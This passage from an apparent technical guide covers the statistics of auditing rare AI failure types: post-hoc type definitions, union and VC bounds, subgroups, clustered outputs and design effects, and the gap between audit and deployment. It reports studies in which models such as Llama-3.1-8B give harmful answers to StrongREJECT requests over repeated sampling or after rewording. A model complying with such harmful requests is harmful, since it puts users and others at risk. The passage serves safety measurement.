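If an auditor can define a failure type in any way after looking at the sample, the estimated prevalence can be wrong by nearly 100 percentage points. For example, the auditor could define a type as "any answer that matches one of the 100,000 sampled answers word for word". Every sampled answer fits this definition, so the estimate is 100%, but if the answers are long, the true prevalence is close to zero.

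### Counting every type the auditor could have defined

One remedy is to apply the union bound to every type the auditor might have defined, including those that never came up. The beekeeping example has 300 such types. Dividing the 5% by 300 widens the interval to between 0.08 and 16 per 100,000, which contains the true rate.

*Optimal Approximations Made Easy* (Csikós and Mustafa, 2020) proves the general version for any finite family of sets. The sample size is still 3 ln(2M/δ)/(ε²p₀), but M is now the size of the whole family.

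A correct count includes every kind of pattern the auditor would have noticed. If the auditor would have noticed any combination of one of 300 topics, one of 50 languages and one of the 24 hours of the day, there are 360,000 candidates, and the formula gives 2.0 million draws. This is only two and a half times the figure for 20 types. However, few combinations this narrow will reach a floor of 1 in 10,000.

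Software can also supply the list. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which each respond to a single recognisable concept. *Position* (2025) recommends these features for discovering unknown concepts because they reduce an unmanageable number of possibilities to a set that researchers can search. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes generating a very large number of hypotheses this way and testing them all together. For 8,192 features, the union bound requires 1.5 million draws. The autoencoder has to be trained on other text, because training it on the audit sample would fit the features to coincidences in that sample.

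Free text allows far more candidates. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, count the text prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token descriptions. Covering all of them takes 13.4 million draws, which is few for so many types but still 17 times the figure for a list of 20.

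### Finding types in one part and estimating them in another

The auditor can instead split the sample at random, read the first part freely, write down definitions, and count each type only in the second part. Since the second part did not influence the definitions, M is just the number of types the auditor wrote down.

In the beekeeping example, a second part of 100,000 answers would contain no invented sources about beekeeping 72% of the time. Pooling the two parts would bring back much of the bias, because the pooled estimate would include the three cases that suggested the category. It would average 1.7 per 100,000, five times the true rate.

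The first part of the sample contributes nothing to the estimates, so this approach needs a larger sample. Suppose an auditor notices a pattern once it has ten cases, as Williams and colleagues assumed. A sample of about 212,000 outputs then gives a 95% chance of at least ten cases of each of 20 types at the floor. Estimating the 20 rates takes another 387,000 outputs by the exact calculation. The total of 599,000 is 55% more than a list written in advance would need, and far less than the 13.4 million needed for all ten-token descriptions.

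*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a split of this kind to find differences between two collections of text, such as patients' accounts of two drugs. The collections averaged 17,000 texts, and half of each was used for exploration. GPT-3 read samples from the exploration halves and proposed 60 differences in plain English. A second model checked the proposals on the same halves and dropped any with a p-value above 0.001. Many of the original 60 did not describe a real difference. Human raters then judged surviving proposals on texts from the other halves. This last step was needed despite the strict threshold, because the p-values were computed on the same halves that GPT-3 had used to form its proposals.

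Types found in the first part may be too rare to study in the second. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder experiment that used 60% of the text for training, 20% for selecting features and 20% for testing them. The twelve features that first looked most selective responded mainly to words that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for the planned test. The experimenters then required at least 60 occurrences before considering a concept. An audit has a similar problem with a type that barely reaches ten cases in the first 212,000 outputs. Its prevalence is probably half the floor or less, so its estimate from the second part has no guaranteed relative error.

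### VC dimension

Some families of types are infinite. For example, if a classifier gives every output a risk score, the auditor may define a type as any range of scores, such as 0.31 to 0.47. The union bound gives no finite sample size for such a family, but many of its members are nearly identical, and the auditor can distinguish only a limited number of them using a sample.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how freely a family of types can fit a sample. A family *shatters* a group of outputs if, for every subset of the group, some type in the family applies to exactly that subset. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest group the family can shatter.

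Score ranges can shatter a pair of outputs with scores of 0.2 and 0.6, because some range contains neither, some only the first, some only the second, and some both. They can't shatter any three outputs, because a range that includes the lowest and highest scores also includes the middle one. For example, any range that includes 0.2 and 0.6 also includes 0.4. The dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many ranges. The word-for-word types have infinite dimension, because a list of texts can pick out any subset of any group of different answers.

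Sauer's lemma states that a family of dimension d can divide m outputs in at most (em/d)ᵈ ways, if m is at least d. For score ranges and a million outputs, this limit is about 1.8 trillion, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable ways. Two ranges that contain the same sampled outputs have the same count, so the proof can apply the union bound to the different divisions of the sample instead of to the types themselves.

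The list of divisions depends on the sample, so the union bound does not apply directly. The proof therefore introduces a hypothetical second sample of the same size. If some type's estimate is far from its true prevalence, its rates in the two samples are probably far apart too. The proof pools the two samples and bounds how often a random split of the pool would produce such a large difference. The union bound applies to this step because the divisions of the pool do not depend on how it is split.

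Li, Long and Srinivasan used a refined version of this argument in 2001 to show that a sufficient sample size is

n = c (d ln(1/p₀) + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²p₀)

where c is a constant that does not depend on the family. They measured error by |p̂ − p|/(p̂ + p + ν), where ν is a small positive number that keeps the ratio from blowing up for very rare types. *Relative (p,ε)-Approximations in Geometry* shows that, up to constants, this is equivalent to a *relative (p, ε)-approximation*, a sample that keeps the relative error within ε for every type above the floor and also limits the error for rarer types. Since this covers the whole family, the auditor can choose a type after seeing the sample. Apart from the constant, no smaller sample size works for every family of dimension d.

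### Why the constants rule out VC bounds for planning

Calculating a sample size from the formula requires a value for c. *Efficient Discovery of Association Rules and Frequent Itemsets through Sampling* (Riondato and Upfal, 2011) reported that no upper bound on c was known, although the corresponding constant for absolute error had been estimated experimentally at 0.5 or less.

The proofs give little help, because each convenient step multiplies the constant. Converting Li, Long and Srinivasan's measure to relative error adds a factor of 16 in *Relative (p,ε)-Approximations in Geometry* and a factor of 162 in the shorter proof in *Carnival of Samplings*. Csikós and Mustafa prove the theorem in two stages. First, comparing the sample with a second one gives a formula with ln(1/(εp₀)) in place of ln(1/p₀). Chaining, which breaks each set into smaller pieces and bounds them separately, then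 removes the ε. In the running example, this reduces the logarithm only from 9.9 to 9.2. But the chaining argument first proves the result for a floor 16 times too high and a relative error twice too large, and correcting both multiplies the sample by 64.

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013) found earlier published proofs incomplete or wrong, and give complete proofs with explicit constants in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*. For the running example's floor, error and confidence, their inequalities require 9.4 million draws for score ranges, and about four million more for each further dimension. If the auditor rounds the scores to 1,000 distinct values, only 500,500 ranges remain, and the ordinary union bound requires 2.0 million draws.

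The union bound can also require fewer draws than a VC bound when the number of types is enormous. Riondato and Upfal studied how to estimate the frequency of every combination of products that shoppers buy together, and proved that the VC dimension of these combinations is at most the number of products in the largest basket. An auditor could similarly tag each output with its features and define types as combinations of tags. If no output has more than six tags from a list of 1,000, the VC dimension is at most 6, and the bound by Cortes and colleagues gives about 26 million draws. The union bound over all 1.4 × 10¹⁵ combinations of up to six tags gives only 4.6 million.

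VC theory is still a good guide to how the required sample size grows, which is roughly in proportion to d. A family of infinite dimension, such as the word-for-word types, has no uniform guarantee at any sample size.

### Subgroups

Auditors often want separate rates for languages, countries, age groups or products. Twenty failure types across 500 segments make 10,000 combinations. This raises ln(2M/δ) from 6.7 to 12.9, so the required sample only about doubles, to 1.55 million.

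The floor of 1 in 10,000 still refers to all outputs. If a failure affects 1 in 10,000 outputs within a segment that holds 1% of traffic, it affects one in a million of all outputs, so estimating it takes 100 times as many draws. With 1.55 million draws, the sample contains about 15,500 outputs from that segment, and the guarantee covers only failures that affect at least 1% of the segment's outputs.

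| Combinations estimated | Where the floor of 1 in 10,000 applies | Draws from all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | All outputs | 802,000 |
| 10,000 | All outputs | 1.55 million |
| 10,000 | Within segments holding 1% of traffic | 155 million |
| 10,000 | Within segments holding 0.2% of traffic | 774 million |

The last row applies to 500 equal segments that do not overlap. Five hundred segments can each hold 1% only if they overlap, for example because one user counts towards a language, a country and an age group. Oversampling a small segment greatly reduces the number of draws needed for its estimates, because 1.55 million outputs drawn directly from it are enough. But doing this for all 500 non-overlapping segments again takes 774 million draws.

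Small segments also produce many false alarms. Suppose one failure type occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs in each of 500 equal segments, and the auditor draws 802,000 outputs. The sample contains about 80 failures. On average, 426 segments have none and about six have two or more. A table of the worst-affected segments would consist of those six, with observed failure rates at least 12 times the average, although all 500 segments have the same true rate.

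If the auditor also chooses the segment boundaries after seeing the data, the family of types grows again. *Journey to the Center of the Point Set* (2017) shows that mixing k families of dimension d gives a family of dimension at most on the order of d·k·ln k. A range of risk scores and a range of user ages each have dimension 2, and crossing them gives dimension 4. The bound by Cortes and colleagues then rises from 9.4 million to 17.5 million draws, with the floor still applied to all outputs.

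### Types described in ordinary language

Most new failure types start as a sentence that the auditor gives to a judge. If a description can be any length, it can quote every output it should cover, so the VC dimension is infinite. With a limit of ten tokens, the dimension is at most 155, because shattering d outputs takes 2ᵈ different descriptions. Even this finite dimension doesn't help, because the bound by Cortes and colleagues would exceed 600 million draws, compared with 13.4 million from counting the descriptions.

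A language model can provide a more useful measure of size. The auditor can give each description s a share δ·P(s) of the error probability, where P(s) is the probability that the model would write exactly that description. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. The sample size for a type with description s is then

n = 3 [ln(2/δ) + ln(1/P(s))] / (ε²p₀)

Short, natural descriptions therefore need a smaller correction than long or strange ones. Akinwande and colleagues used a language model in this way to tighten their bounds for image prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applied the idea to descriptions of hate speech, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table combines the probabilities measured in that paper with the running example's floor, error and confidence.

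| Description | ln(1/P(s)) | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 | 2.5 million |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 26.9 | 3.7 million |
| A 30-word definition listing race, religion and other characteristics | 83.3 | 10.4 million |

So families of failure types described in ordinary language have a usable size, but splitting the sample requires far fewer outputs, 599,000 for 20 types.

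The probabilities in the table come from a model that had first read a short statement of the task. Without that statement, ln(1/P(s)) for the second description rises to 39.6, and the required sample grows to 5.2 million. An auditor could also tell the model in advance that the descriptions will be of chatbot failures. Telling it what the sample contains would make the chosen descriptions even more probable, but would break the guarantee unless the information came from a part of the sample that the auditor excluded from the estimates.

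Experiments suggest that short descriptions have little capacity to fit noise. Akinwande and colleagues searched token by token for CLIP prompts that would classify a set of training images as accurately as possible. When they randomly changed some of the training labels, accuracy fell on the training images as well as on new ones, so the search did not find prompts that fit the wrong labels, whereas conventional neural networks can fit even random labels. An auditor could run a similar test by picking ordinary outputs at random and checking whether any short description makes the judge flag those outputs and no others.

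The published bounds are still far too loose for rare failures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, Akinwande and colleagues bounded the error rate at 6.3%. The actual rate was 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on new ones. A margin of four percentage points over the training error is impressive for image classification, but it is 400 times the floor in the running example. Madras and colleagues had only 160 labelled comments and reported a best bound of 46.8%, against a measured error of 11.2%. Their formula as printed gives 61% for the same inputs.

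All of these calculations require a fixed judge, because a description does not define a set of outputs until a judge applies it. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), for example, defines the meaning of a description as the majority verdict of human raters. If the auditor changes the judge or rewrites its instructions after seeing the counts, every description may refer to a different set of outputs, and the union bound has to cover those sets too. The judge must also not have learned from the audit sample. Akinwande and colleagues make the same assumption about CLIP but could not check it because CLIP's training data is not public.

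## Outputs that are not independent draws

The Chernoff bound for each failure type requires the sampled outputs to be independent. Model outputs in a sample are often not independent, and a million of them can then give estimates no more accurate than those from a much smaller independent sample.

### What the bounds require

The Chernoff bound still holds when independent outputs have different failure rates. Suppose output i fails with probability pᵢ. Its factor in the derivation then has an average of at most exp(pᵢ(exp(t) − 1)). Multiplying the factors adds the exponents, so the sum of the pᵢ replaces np and nothing else changes. *Dynamic Combinatorial Assignment* (2023) states the bound in this form. An auditor can therefore draw a fixed number of outputs from each language, in proportion to traffic, even if the model fails ten times as often in one language as in another.

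Drawing outputs from a finite log without replacement also creates dependence, because each failure drawn leaves one fewer in the log. The Chernoff derivation still works under this kind of dependence. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) restates Hoeffding's result that the average of any continuous convex function of the total is no larger without replacement than with it, and exp(tK) is such a function of K.

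Sampling without replacement gives more precise estimates than independent draws. If an auditor reads 802,000 of the million outputs in a log, the relative standard error for a type at the floor is 5.0% instead of 11.2%. Bardenet and Maillard describe Serfling's version of Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces the number of draws n with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N) for a log of N outputs. Here, 802,000 draws count as about four million. The gain applies only to estimates of the failure rate in that log, not to estimates of the model's underlying rate.

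### How outputs come to fail together

A *cluster* is a group of outputs that share a source and so tend to fail together. The clearest case is a set of answers to one prompt. A model that has answered a dangerous request once is much more likely to answer the same request again than to answer a dangerous request picked at random.

Answers in one conversation also form a cluster. The model's input includes its earlier answers, so a fabricated fact in the second answer can reappear in the fifth. Conversations with the same user share that user's interests and ways of asking, and sometimes notes the product has stored about the user.

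Test prompts often share an origin too. Kaur points out that red-team suites usually grow from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, builds 5,180 questions from fewer than 120 rules. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. In one of its tests, this groups 670 judged answers into 52 clusters.

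Some repeated answers are nearly copies. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable one. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran each of 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature 0 and got nearly identical results. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

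In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models using five random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. At temperature 0, the decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because of inconsistent judging. At temperature 1.0, it changed for 13% to 24%. Reusing one seed, or serving stored answers to repeated questions, removes even this variation.

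AI agents can share outside services and memory as well as a prompt. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tools, outside services, time limits and retry rules among the things that change an agent's results from run to run. If a search service breaks for an hour, every agent that depends on it during that hour may invent findings. Agents that write to a common memory can also pass mistakes directly to one another.

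Even separate calls to a chatbot may not give independent outputs. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, note that a regenerated answer in ChatGPT may depend on previous attempts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated answers as independent for convenience, but warns that shared model state, temporary server conditions and rate limits could make the resulting intervals too narrow.

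Clustering hardly matters when few sampled outputs share a source. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Users rarely repeat each other's prompts, and allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt barely changed the standard errors. Clustering also hardly matters for single answers drawn at random from a large log.

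### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly outputs in a cluster fail together. Let c be the chance that an output fails, given that another output from the same cluster has failed. Then

ρ = (c − p)/(1 − p)

If the outputs in a cluster fail independently, c equals p and ρ is 0. If they always fail together, ρ is 1. For a rare failure, p is tiny, so ρ is almost equal to c.

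The correlation increases the variance of the failure count. In a cluster of m outputs, each output contributes a variance of p(1 − p), as in an independent sample. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the cluster's count is therefore

mp(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise estimate.

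Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 produces a failure 10% of the time and the rest never do, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The auditor draws 10,000 prompts and samples each one 100 times. If one answer fails, another answer to the same prompt has a 10% chance of failing, so ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt, is about 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.0999, or 10.9, so the million outputs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 92,000 independent ones would.

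The relative standard error is 33% here, whereas it would be 10% with a million independent outputs. On average, the sample contains only ten vulnerable prompts, each with about ten failures, so the total number of failures depends mostly on how many vulnerable prompts the auditor draws. The estimate misses the true rate by more than 50% in about 12% of such samples, compared with about one sample in a million if the million outputs were independent.

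*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how often language models name individual people in answers that cite sources, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three standard tests. Accounting for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Squaring these factors gives design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2.

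Different calculations from the same data can give different design effects. *DiagnosticIQ* reports a correlation of 0.896 and a design effect of about 40, which reduces its 5,180 questions to an effective sample size of about 130. But its intervals calculated with each rule as one unit are only 3.2 times as wide as those that ignore clustering, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500.

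When clusters differ in size, the m in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, which gives large clusters more weight. Suppose a sample contains ten answers to each of 990 users and 1,000 answers to each of ten others, and ρ is 0.1. Using the average of 19.9 answers per user gives a design effect of 2.9. The correct figure is 52, because about half of the 19,900 answers went to ten people.

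A weak correlation across the whole sample can reduce precision more than a strong one within small clusters. If every pair of outputs has correlation ρ, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. Suppose that agents share a memory, and that one failure raises every other output's chance of failing from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Then ρ is only 0.0001, but no sample can give more precision than 10,000 independent outputs would. The relative standard error stays above 100% however many outputs the auditor reads.

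### Sampling one request 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how many prompts have a small chance of failure that a single answer would miss. Angell and colleagues gave five models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without adding any tricks to get around their safety training. Each model answered each request once without randomness, then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A judging model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

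| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from five to about 232. The change in temperature can't account for all of this increase, because the share kept rising with more attempts at temperature 1.0. The ranking of models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B giving harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but to more after 1,000 attempts.

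The judge's mistakes are a more serious concern. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never failed. But even if all of Olmo-3-7B's flagged answers were mistakes spread evenly over the requests, the judge would be wrong only about twice in 100,000 answers. If it errs equally often on Llama-3.1-8B, its mistakes would cause at least one flag on about 18% of requests, far below 74%.

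The 74% is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. If each of those 232 requests produced exactly one harmful answer, the failure rate over all 3.13 million answers would be about 1 in 13,500. This kind of share also depends on the number of attempts, so an auditor should always report the two together.

A single wording is also a poor guide to how a model handles a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, then used a faster method, importance sampling, to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to each. For Llama-3.1-8B, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer, while one of its rewordings had a 28% chance. Ten thousand samples of the original wording would almost certainly have included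 no harmful answers.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

An auditor who wants the overall prevalence should usually choose more prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the reason for a different kind of average, but the same formula applies to failure rates. With n outputs in total and m per prompt, the variance of the estimate is

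(m · V_between + V_within)/n

V_between is the variance of the failure rate across prompts, and V_within is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. For a fixed n, only the first term depends on m, so one answer per prompt is best whenever failure rates differ between prompts. If every prompt has the same failure rate, V_between is zero and repeated answers are as good as new prompts.

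The table divides a million outputs in five ways for the failure in the worked example.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Effective sample size | Relative standard error | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10% | below 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 527,000 | 14% | below 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92,000 | 33% | below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 100% | 37% |
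| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 316% | 90% |

The design in the last row is nearly the same as a third of the StrongREJECT experiment. It would estimate prevalence very poorly, but it can reveal a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers to any one of the 100 prompts.

The calculation changes if prompts are expensive. Suppose that writing a new prompt costs r times as much as generating and judging one answer. The best number of answers per prompt is then

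m = √(r(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.1 and r = 100, this gives m = 30. Prompts from a log cost almost nothing, so m returns to one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also finds that one answer per prompt is best when new prompts are free. When new prompts have a cost, its optimal number of answers per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the cost ratio instead of the square root. The paper starts from a cruder bound that does not separate variation between prompts from variation between answers.

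When the set of prompts is fixed, collecting more answers per prompt reduces the error only up to a point. With the 10,000 prompts of the worked example, one answer per prompt gives a relative standard error of 100%, ten give 44% and 100 give 33%. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 32%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same limit for judges that rate one answer repeatedly. Ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

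Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between answers. In one example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. Temperature 0 raises every chance above one half to 1 and lowers the rest to 0, which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature can also hide failures in an audit. A prompt that fails 10% of the time at the normal temperature may never fail at temperature 0, and the failure in the worked example would then disappear from the sample.

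Reusing prompts helps in comparing two models. Prompts that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for the other, and subtracting the two scores on each prompt removes this shared variation. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, using the same prompts halves the variance of the estimated difference. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt and applies the design effect only when it compares different groups of prompts.

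### Intervals for a clustered sample

An auditor who can still choose the sample can avoid the problem by drawing one output per cluster. Cutting an existing sample down to one output per cluster is much less attractive. In the worked example, keeping one answer to each of the 10,000 prompts gives a valid independent sample, but it should contain only one failure.

Taking one answer from each conversation can also change what the auditor is measuring. Every conversation then counts equally, so an answer from a long conversation is less likely to be selected than one from a short conversation. If answers in long conversations fail more often, the estimate will be lower than the true failure rate per answer. The auditor can weight each selected answer by the number of answers in its conversation, or draw answers at random from the whole log.

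Someone who already has several outputs per cluster can treat the cluster as the unit, calculating a failure rate for each cluster and then the standard error across clusters. Miller gives a formula for a *clustered standard error*, which uses the same information without a separate averaging step. For rare failures it becomes very simple. If cluster j contains Kⱼ of the K failures, the relative standard error is approximately

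√(sum of Kⱼ²)/K

If 100 failures come from 100 different prompts, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is √100/100, or 10%. If they come from three prompts, with 50, 30 and 20 failures, it is √(50² + 30² + 20²)/100 = √3,800/100, or 62%.

This formula becomes unreliable when only a few clusters contain failures. If samples contain three failing prompts on average, each with the same number of failures, the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) contains the true rate in only about 80% of samples. In 5% of samples, no prompts fail and the interval shrinks to zero. With an average of ten failing prompts, the interval contains the true rate in about 93% of samples.

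Economists have a similar problem when they study a policy that affected only a few regions. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that clustered standard errors are too small in such cases. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) adds that the problem depends on the number of affected units, not their share of the total. An auditor who finds failures on only three prompts therefore can't rely on the interval just because thousands of other prompts never failed.

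An alternative, the *beta-binomial* model, assumes that each cluster has its own failure rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian version for small clustered tests, where intervals based on the normal approximation fail. Kaur also prefers this model to putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. However, the interval depends on the beta distribution fitting the data, which an auditor can hardly check with only three failing prompts.

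Counting failing prompts instead of failing answers permits an exact interval, but only for the share of prompts that fail. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. The exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive single answers, but nobody can calculate the rate per answer because the report does not give the number of harmful answers. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from leading developers and found none that described the dependence between outputs.

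When no failures are observed, the rule of three gives a valid upper limit on prevalence if it is applied to prompts instead of answers. If none of the million answers in the worked example had failed, applying the rule to answers would give a limit of 3 in a million, which is too low. Applying it to the 10,000 prompts limits the chance that a random prompt produces at least one failure in 100 answers to 3 in 10,000. This chance is at least as high as the chance that the prompt's first answer fails, which is the prevalence, so 3 in 10,000 is also a valid limit on the prevalence. It is 100 times as high as the naive limit, and it holds for any kind of dependence between answers to the same prompt.

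Davidov and colleagues also use the prompt as the independent unit, but to predict how many answers a user can request before the first unsafe one. They prove a guarantee that holds under any dependence between answers to the same prompt. The prompts must be independent draws, and the experimenter has to decide how many answers to request for each prompt before seeing any of them.

### Chernoff bounds for dependent outputs

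The design effect describes the variance but, unlike the Chernoff bound, does not limit the chance of a large error. Svante Janson's 2004 inequality limits that chance for partly dependent outputs. *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) summarizes the proof, which splits the dependent total into sums of independent variables.

With N prompts and m answers to each, the sample splits into m groups, with the first answer to every prompt in one group, the second answers in another, and so on. Each group contains N independent outputs, and the overall sample proportion is the average of the m group proportions. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The Chernoff bound for one group of N outputs therefore also holds for the whole sample, even though the groups depend on each other.

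In the general case, we can link any two outputs that might depend on each other, then color the outputs so that linked ones never match. Outputs of the same color are then independent. Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2015), in *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds*, prove a version of the inequality that divides the exponent by the *fractional chromatic number*, χ*. This is roughly the smallest number of colors needed when an output may be divided among several colors. *On the number of generalized Sidon sets* (2018) uses a simpler form, which divides the exponent by one more than the largest number of links at any output.

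Janson's basic inequality limits absolute error, so it is as wasteful for rare failures as Hoeffding's. Pelekis and colleagues also give a version that uses the variance, which is at most np in total. Their exponent then becomes the one from the full Chernoff bound divided by χ*, and the sample size for M failure types is

n = 3χ* ln(2M/δ)/(ε²p₀)

For separate clusters of m outputs each, χ* is m. The running example then requires 802,000 clusters, or 80.2 million outputs at 100 answers per prompt. This bound assumes the worst case, in which all answers to a prompt are copies, so extra answers add nothing to the guarantee. If the auditor knew that ρ was at most 0.1, multiplying 802,000 by the design effect would suggest about 8.7 million outputs, but the proof would not cover that figure.

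Gavinsky, Saks and colleagues (2012), in *A Tail Bound for Read-k Families of Functions*, give a bound that suits overlapping clusters. It applies when each output depends on some independent sources, such as a prompt, a user and a shared document, and no source influences more than k outputs. The exponent is then the ordinary Chernoff exponent divided by k. *Joint Alignment From Pairwise Differences with a Noisy Oracle* (2020) gives a version of the bound for relative error.

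Suppose that each answer shares its prompt with nine others and its user with another 19. Each answer is then linked to 28 others, so the simpler form of Janson's inequality divides the exponent by 29. The bound by Gavinsky and colleagues divides it by 20, because no prompt or user influences more than 20 answers. They also explain that the more familiar Azuma inequality would not help, because it becomes useful only when the error in the count is at least about the square root of the number of sources. With a million sources, that error is 1,000 failures, ten times the expected count at the floor.

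### A different effective sample size for each failure type

Since ρ depends on how a failure is spread over the clusters, one sample has a different effective size for each failure type. The table shows four types with the same prevalence, 1 in 10,000, in a sample of 10,000 prompts with 100 answers each.

| Where the failure occurs | ρ | Effective sample size | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
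| All prompts, 1 answer in 10,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1 prompt in 100, 1% of answers | 0.01 | 505,000 | 14% |
| 1 prompt in 1,000, 10% of answers | 0.1 | 92,000 | 33% |
| 1 prompt in 10,000, every answer | 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

Larsen found that the consistency of answers to a repeated prompt varied widely by subject. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers led to the same decision. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A failure to refuse copyrighted text may therefore appear in some answers to many prompts, whereas a failure on self-harm, if there is one, may affect nearly every answer to a few prompts. The evidence is indirect, because Larsen varied the temperature as well as the seed and sorted the prompts by keyword.

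An auditor can estimate ρ for each type from the sample. With m answers per prompt and Kⱼ failures at prompt j, the estimate for a rare failure is

ρ ≈ (sum of Kⱼ(Kⱼ − 1))/((m − 1)K)

For the three prompts with 50, 30 and 20 failures, this gives an estimated correlation of 0.37 and a design effect of 38. But another sample could easily contain one such prompt or six, and the result would be very different. A failure type seen only once always gets an estimate of zero, whatever its true correlation.

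The correlation for one type is therefore a poor guide to another, and an average over all 20 types would be misleading. For a rare type, an auditor can plan as if ρ were 1. If all clusters are the same size, the effective sample size is then the number of clusters. In the running example, the simultaneous guarantee then requires 802,000 clusters by the Chernoff formula, or 387,000 by the exact calculation if the auditor draws one output from each cluster.

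## When the sample differs from deployment

A sample of 387,000 independent outputs describes only the population it came from. A developer who audits a model before release has to sample some other population, because deployed outputs do not exist yet. An outside auditor usually can't see the deployed outputs even after release.

Let p be the prevalence of a failure type in deployment, q its prevalence in the population that the auditor sampled, and q̂ the estimate. Then

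q̂ − p = (q̂ − q) + (q − p)

Increasing n shrinks the gap between q̂ and q, which is sampling error, in proportion to 1/√n. It doesn't change the gap between q and p, which comes from sampling the wrong population.

Suppose a failure occurs in 1.3 of every 10,000 deployed outputs but in only 1 of every 10,000 in the audited population. If the auditor draws 100,000 outputs, the exact 95% interval contains the deployed rate in 93% of samples. With a million outputs, it does so in 22% of samples, and with ten million, almost never, because the interval narrows around the audited population's rate.

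### Why the two populations differ

Most audits leave out some traffic. If a share w of deployed outputs comes from users or products outside the audit, and the failure has prevalence r among them, then

p = (1 − w)q + wr

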